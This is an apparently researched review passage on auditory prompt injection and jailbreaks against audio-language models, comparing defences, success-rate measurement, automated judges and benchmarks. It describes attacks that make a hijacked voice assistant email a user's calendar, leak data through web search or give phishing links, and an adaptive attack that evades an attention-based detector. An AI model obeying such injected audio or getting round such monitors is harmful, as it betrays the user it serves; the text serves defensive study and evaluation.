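Defences for speech recognisers protect the transcript, but an audio-language model may not produce one. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) noted that researchers had developed few defences specifically for jailbreaks through audio and video. A year later, the AudioHijack paper described no dedicated defence against auditory prompt injection either, so Chen and colleagues adapted existing methods.

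The first defence was a warning in the model's prompt, with one example of a normal exchange and one of an injected instruction. For most kinds of misbehaviour, it lowered the attack's success rate on Voxtral Mini by less than seven percentage points. The warning was only text in the prompt, so the model could fail to follow it. It failed even though Chen and colleagues had computed the attack audio for the unprotected model and had not adapted it to the defence.

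They then had the model check whether each of its answers matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of normal recordings. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, Nora's assistant would raise about 140 false alarms for every attack it caught. The check missed almost all attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim it couldn't hear the audio, because such answers can look normal. It did better with openly malicious answers.

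Two other methods checked how much the model's output changed when they altered the audio. With $p$ for the model's original probabilities and $q$ for those after the change, they measured

$$D=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

$D$ is zero if nothing changes. Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model gave an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how many were hidden. The equal error rate was still 21% to 36%, which is too high for a security check.

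Distorting the sound as in WaveGuard gave an AUC below 0.6, little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues compared probabilities instead of transcripts, so this isn't quite a test of the original WaveGuard. They also list only four of its five distortions, omitting the one that rebuilds the audio from a spectrogram, which had worked best against adaptive attacks on DeepSpeech.

#### Watching where the model's attention goes

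AudioHijack works partly by shifting the model's attention from the user's words to the altered audio, and the most successful detector looked for that shift. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention each part of the model gave to the audio and to the request, then trained a simple classifier on the differences. The classifier caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

They then adapted the attack by lowering $\kappa$, its target for the minimum attention to the audio. The detector now caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The rate of intended misbehaviour fell by at most ten percentage points.

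Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and detectability. An attack that draws more attention to the audio works more often but is easier to detect. In this test, the trade-off favoured the attacker. If an attack originally works 85% of the time, and the detector is equally likely to catch successful and failed attempts, about 6% of attempts succeed without an alarm at first ($0.85\times0.07$). After the change, at least 23% do ($0.75\times0.31$).

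The 69% detection rate may be optimistic, because a more determined attacker could probably do better. The adapted attack only reduced the attention it drew. It didn't include the detector's score in its calculation, whereas the attack on WaveGuard had included the second transcript.

### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

A developer can also plan for some attacks to succeed by limiting the damage they can do. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce these limits. Even if a perturbation changes the tool call the model writes, it can't change the rules that the software applies to every call.

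The AudioHijack experiments provide only indirect evidence for this approach. Voxtral Mini's requests for confirmation stopped some attacks that tried to email the user's calendar, but this wasn't a controlled test because when to request confirmation was left to the model. Chen and colleagues did not test restricted tools, a separation between audio and instructions, or confirmation enforced by software.

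The assistant could ask for confirmation on a second channel by showing a request on Nora's phone and waiting for her to tap a button. The software should write this request directly from the tool call, for example "Email your calendar to this address?", because a hijacked model could describe the action misleadingly. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini shows the danger of accepting a spoken "yes" instead. People stop reading requests that appear too often, so it makes sense to ask only before actions that could do real harm. Nora also can't safely tap a screen while driving.

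**Restricted tools.** An assistant doesn't need email to summarise the plumber's message. If the software disables the email tool for that task, a hijacked model can still write the tool call, but the software won't run it. Web search can also leak information, because a hijacked model could put private details in a query. If Nora asks the assistant to add the plumber's visit to her calendar, it needs calendar access, so an attacker could still make it enter the wrong time.

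**Separating audio from instructions.** One model without tools could process the plumber's message and pass a text summary to a second model, which has tools and carries out Nora's requests. The altered audio would never reach the second model. It could still make the first model write a malicious instruction in the summary, but a filter could check that text. The second model would also have to treat the summary strictly as information, and the failed warning in the AudioHijack tests suggests that telling it to do so isn't enough. Separation is harder in a live conversation, where Nora's request and the sound of her television reach the assistant through the same microphone.

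## How are these attacks tested, and what do the success rates mean?

Users can't tell how much danger they are in from a reported 90% success rate without knowing how the attack was tested. The attackers may have sent a file to a model whose weights they knew, or played a sound in a room to a product they knew nothing about. They may have had one try or 600. A program, a person or a language model may have decided which tries succeeded.

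### What counts as a success?

In attacks on speech recognisers, success often means getting the exact transcript the attacker wanted, which a program can check by comparing two strings. With an audio-language model, researchers can check whether the reply contains the attacker's target string, whether it shows the behaviour the attacker intended, or whether the assistant completed the tool call. If someone altered the plumber's message to make Nora's assistant email her calendar to a stranger, the tool call would be sending that email.

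These measures can give quite different results. When Chen and colleagues used AudioHijack to attack Voxtral Mini's calendar and email tools, the target sentence appeared in 89% of replies, but the attack's success rate for completing the action was only 59%. They calculated the lower figure as a product:

$$0.63\times0.97\times0.96\approx0.59$$

The model called the tools in 63% of trials. Of those calls, 97% had the correct syntax, and 96% of the correctly written calls ran with the right tool name and details. Multiplying these shares gives an overall success rate of about 59%. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because each share counts only the cases that passed the previous step. Most failures came at the first step, so perfect syntax and execution would have raised the rate only to 63%.

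A string match can also understate an attack's success rate. With Phi-4-Multimodal, the target sentence for a web search appeared word for word in 89% of trials, but the search succeeded in 91%.

A jailbreak has no single correct answer to compare with, so researchers have to define which replies count as harmful. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counted an attack as successful if the reply was longer than 50 words and Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled it harmful. The length rule excludes empty promises to help, but also short, dangerous answers. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score each reply from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a success. A reply can get a 4 for containing forbidden content even if it doesn't do what the user asked.

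Researchers also choose which trials to include in the success rate. In one version of the DUPLEX JAIL attack, the attacker interrupted PersonaPlex only after it began to refuse, which happened in about 84% of the AdvBench trials. Roh and colleagues counted all the trials and reported a 35.6% success rate for harmful answers. If they had left out the trials without an interruption, the rate could have been as high as 42%.

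The AudioHijack tests on commercial agents used only attacks that had already worked on a local model. If a fifth of new attacks failed on the local model and would also fail on the agent, the 65% success rate for tool misuse on Mistral's Voxtral Mini agent would drop to 52% across all new attacks.

### The main studies compared

The table gives one success rate from each of the main studies and the conditions under which it was measured. "File" includes recorded audio that researchers fed directly into a live model.

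| Study and target | Delivery | Model weights | Tries | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | File | Used | 1 | Exact transcript | 100% |
| Yakura and Sakuma, DeepSpeech | Loudspeaker | Used | Best of 500 versions | Exact transcript in every play | 100% |
| Devil's Whisper, five products | Loudspeaker | Not used | Up to 30 plays | Product accepted the command at least twice | 98% of commands |
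| Wenger and colleagues, WeChat | Loudspeaker | Not used | 6 clones | App accepted the login | 64% of users |
| Raina and colleagues, Whisper | File | Used | 1 | Empty transcript | At least 97.8% |
| AudioJailbreak, Qwen-Audio at 1 m | Loudspeaker | Used | 10 | Target refusal | 100% of requests |
| Chen and colleagues, Voxtral Mini | File | Used | 1 | Completed calendar and email calls | 59% |
| Roh and colleagues, PersonaPlex | File | Not used | 1 | Harmful answer, according to a classifier | 40.3% |
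| Yu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash | File | Not used | 30 rounds | Harmful answer, according to GPT-4o | 98.26% |
| Seth and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | File | Not used | 1 | Model accepted a false claim, according to GPT-5.2 | 79.65% |
| Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4o-Audio | File | Not used | 32 edits | Long, harmful answer, according to Llama Guard 3 | 8.4% |
| Peng and colleagues, 12 models | File | Not used | 30 rounds | Score of 4 or 5 from GPT-4o | 96.2% |

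Only four of the twelve rows involve a loudspeaker. In all four, the rate depends on repeated tries or on choosing the best of many versions, so none of them shows how likely a newly made sound is to work the first time someone plays it.

### How much do extra tries help?

Kassis and Hengartner's formula for repeated attempts with voice clones applies to other attacks too. AudioHijack's attack success rate for getting Voxtral Small to give a phishing link was 14%. Over five independent tries, that becomes

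$$1-(1-0.14)^5\approx0.53$$

An attack that usually fails would then have a better than even chance of working.

However, the 14% is an average over 50 attack recordings. Perhaps seven of them work every time and the other 43 never do. In that case, someone who picked one at random and played it five times would still have only a 14% chance of success. Playing five different recordings would give them a better chance.

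Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of extra tries. They made 32 versions of each of 262 harmful spoken requests by changing features such as speed, accent and background noise. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 13.3% of the original recordings, but for 48.8% of the requests it gave a harmful answer to at least one version. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o-Audio were 0.7% and 8.4%. If each version had even an 8% chance of succeeding against Qwen2-Audio, independent of the others, at least one version would have succeeded for 93% of the requests. Qwen2-Audio evidently refuses some requests reliably, however they sound.

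Attacks within a benchmark are also hard to compare when they get different numbers of tries. In *JALMBench*, an attack that tried 40 persuasive wordings of each request succeeded at least once for 90.4% of requests. Another attack made up to 600 changes to the sound and succeeded for 54.2%. A fixed jailbreak text, used once per request, succeeded for 42.3%. The wordings seem more effective than the changes in sound, since they did better with far fewer tries, but these totals don't show how much better they are than the fixed text.

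Peng and colleagues found that attacks with success rates above 60% usually took at least 100 seconds, which they considered impractical. That delay may be impractical for a stranger in Nora's kitchen, but a user who wants to jailbreak their own assistant can easily wait two minutes. The user can also retry with little trouble, whereas the stranger risks attracting attention each time he plays a sound.

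### When another model is the judge

Automated judges make it possible to score thousands of replies, but they make mistakes. Suppose a judge misses a share $m$ of harmful replies and wrongly counts a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true rate is $r$, the reported rate is

$$r_{\text{reported}}=r(1-m)+(1-r)f$$

If the judge misses no harmful answers ($m=0$) but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones ($f=2\%$), a true success rate of 90% is measured as 90.2%, but a true rate of 1% is measured as about 3%. False alarms therefore matter most for models that rarely give harmful answers. In *JALMBench*, GPT-4o-Audio's measured rate for ordinary spoken requests was 3.3%, or about eight of 246. When people checked 180 of the judge's decisions, they found a false-positive rate of 1.7%. At that rate, about four of the eight could be mistakes.

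Repeated tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it had a 1.7% chance of marking each harmless reply as a success, independently of the others, an attack with 30 tries would appear to succeed on 40% of the requests that the model never really answered. The results suggest that the real effect is smaller, because at that error rate an attack with 600 tries would appear to succeed on nearly every request, and the attack with 600 tries had a success rate of only 54.2%. But the attack with the 96.2% rate also used GPT-4o to revise its requests and score the replies along the way. An attack that keeps revising until GPT-4o gives a high score may exploit some of GPT-4o's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses.

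Two credible judge models can also disagree. Peng and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 as a filter to block harmful replies. With the fixed jailbreak text, GPT-4o rated 42.3% of requests as successes before filtering and 24.4% after, so Llama Guard apparently let through more than half of the replies that GPT-4o rated harmful. Llama Guard was the judge in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, so the two benchmarks could report very different success rates for the same replies.

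Judges can agree with each other, or give the same verdict on repeated runs, and still be wrong. GPT-4o's decisions in *JALMBench* changed in only 0.83% of cases over three runs, but it could have repeated the same mistakes each time. Chen and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three models from different companies, so the result depends less on any one model's quirks. Seth and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with people on 200 examples and found 92.4% agreement, or about 15 disagreements. That agreement is high enough to show that Gemini 3 Pro often accepted false claims, but the judge is too imprecise to rank models a few points apart. Their paper also reports 95.35% for Audio Flamingo 3 in the abstract but 99.19% in the table, for what appears to be the same test.

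### Would another test give the same result?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same recording can succeed in one run and fail in the next. In Roh and colleagues' three runs with PersonaPlex-RL and a half-second delay, the rate of harmful answers averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. A difference of two or three points between delays could easily disappear in another run.

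Cheng and colleagues used only one reply per recording. On GPT-4o-Audio, a single edit to the openly harmful requests raised the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, or four answers out of 262.

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. AudioHijack's success rates on Voxtral Mini changed little when Chen and colleagues lowered the temperature from its default of 0.7. When they raised it to 1.3, the rates stayed above 60% for most kinds of misbehaviour. The extra randomness reduced the success rate more for tool misuse, because a tool call has to follow an exact format.

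A company can also change its product without telling anyone. Peng and colleagues recorded the dated version of GPT-4o-Audio they tested, so other researchers can at least see which model the results describe. Mistral's agents in the AudioHijack tests had names ending in "latest", and those names may later refer to different models. Commercial judges can change too, so the same replies might get different scores.

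Telling companies about a flaw before publication gives them time to fix it, so the published success rate may already be out of date. Chen and colleagues sent example attacks to Mistral and Microsoft. A company could block those examples without fixing the underlying weakness, so a fair retest would need newly computed recordings. The paper reports no such retest.

### Would anyone notice the change?

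Researchers often use signal measures to support a claim that people won't notice an attack. These include the signal-to-noise ratio; PESQ, which estimates how listeners would rate the quality of speech against a reference recording; and STOI, which estimates how easy the speech is to understand, with 1 as the best score. Chen and colleagues reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.27 dB, a PESQ score of 3.16 and a STOI score of 0.92 for speech altered by AudioHijack.

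These figures don't count the echoes, because the reference recording already had them. If the difference between the echoed recording and the original had a tenth of the original's power, the altered audio would have a ratio of about 10 dB compared with the original, however small the attack's further changes were. That figure would be misleading in the other direction, because people are used to echoes and may not mind them. We can't tell from either figure whether Nora would notice.

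The choice of reference also affects the comparison with older methods. Speech with added noise had a ratio of 22.15 dB at best, about 7 dB worse than AudioHijack's, but only AudioHijack's figure excludes the echoes. The comparison also left out the methods designed most directly to escape notice, which hide perturbations below the hearing threshold, because simple filtering can remove those perturbations.

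The results of a listening test depend on what the researchers ask. Yakura and Sakuma found that up to 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, which they would have missed if they had asked only about words. Researchers also need clean recordings as a control, because people sometimes report noise in those too. Small groups provide little evidence that an attack goes unnoticed. Even if 39% of people would notice a change, there is about a 5% chance that none of six listeners would.

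AudioHijack still needs a listening test, which could compare the original recording, the copy with ordinary echoes and the attack. Each listener could hear one version, without knowing that the experiment was about security.

### What do the security benchmarks cover?

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, which makes comparisons easier. Spoofing researchers have had ASVspoof since 2015, but security benchmarks for audio-language models are much newer, and most focus on jailbreaks.

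*Jailbreak-AudioBench* contains 4,700 harmful requests in synthetic speech, with 20 edited versions of each. The edits greatly change the attack success rate for some models and barely affect it for others. Adding machine noise raised the rate on openly harmful requests from 31.3% to 59.9% for SALMONN-13B, but lowered it from 16.8% to 10.7% for Qwen2-Audio. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) describes AJailBench, a benchmark of 1,495 spoken jailbreaks in ten categories. Rather than relying only on a fixed list of edits, it searches for changes that make each jailbreak more effective while preserving its meaning.

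Using synthetic speech may not seriously limit these tests. Peng and colleagues had six people record harmful requests and found an average success rate of 21.5%, compared with 22.1% for the synthetic versions. But these were clean recordings, so the comparison doesn't cover speech picked up from across a room.

*JALMBench* tests eight attacks and five defences on 12 models. The best defence, a prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests, reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 34.1%, but also made some models less accurate on ordinary questions. The most successful attack, AdvWave, had a 96.2% success rate. The version tested rewrites the text of a request and reads it aloud, so the result mainly shows the effect of persistent rewording. Peng and colleagues present it as evidence that models are vulnerable to direct changes to the audio signal, but it provides little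 evidence about such changes.

The same paper argues that discrete audio tokens help a model apply its text safety training to speech. Part of its evidence is that GLM-4-Voice had nearly equal attack success rates for text (18.7%) and speech (19.5%). Elsewhere the paper gives the speech rate as 26.4%, which would leave a clear gap. Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous features, also had nearly equal rates, so the case for discrete tokens is weak.

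*AudioTrust* is broader, with more than 4,420 recordings that cover fairness, false descriptions of sounds, safety, privacy, robustness and authentication. The robustness tests include background noise, echoes and people talking over each other. The authentication tests are closer to Nora's problem with cloned voices, and their results suggest that stricter instructions can help models resist such voices.

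*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compares benchmarks in the same six areas. It counts an area as covered only if the benchmark has examples, labels or measurements for it, not just a mention in the paper. Live timing and playback through loudspeakers aren't separate areas, so a benchmark could cover all six without testing either.

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* and *JALMBench* mostly test single requests. Peng and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.0 Flash and SALMONN often replied that they would help but gave no further answer, so a second request might have produced a fuller one. DUPLEX JAIL tests interruptions, but only on open models with recorded audio. A similar benchmark for commercial services would have to account for network delay, or it might record an interruption at the wrong point in the answer.

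Neither benchmark's main experiments play the attacks through a loudspeaker. A good playback test would use rooms and devices that the attackers hadn't used to prepare their audio, and would report every attempt. It would also play ordinary speech as a control, because a model that can't recognize speech from across the room would appear to resist every attack.

The largest gap for Nora is auditory prompt injection. Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of misbehaviour and called for a benchmark covering more kinds. Such a benchmark could give the assistant an altered voice message, an ordinary request from the user and access to realistic tools, then record which actions the assistant completed. It should also include unaltered messages, because an assistant that refused to process any recording would resist every attack but be useless to Nora.
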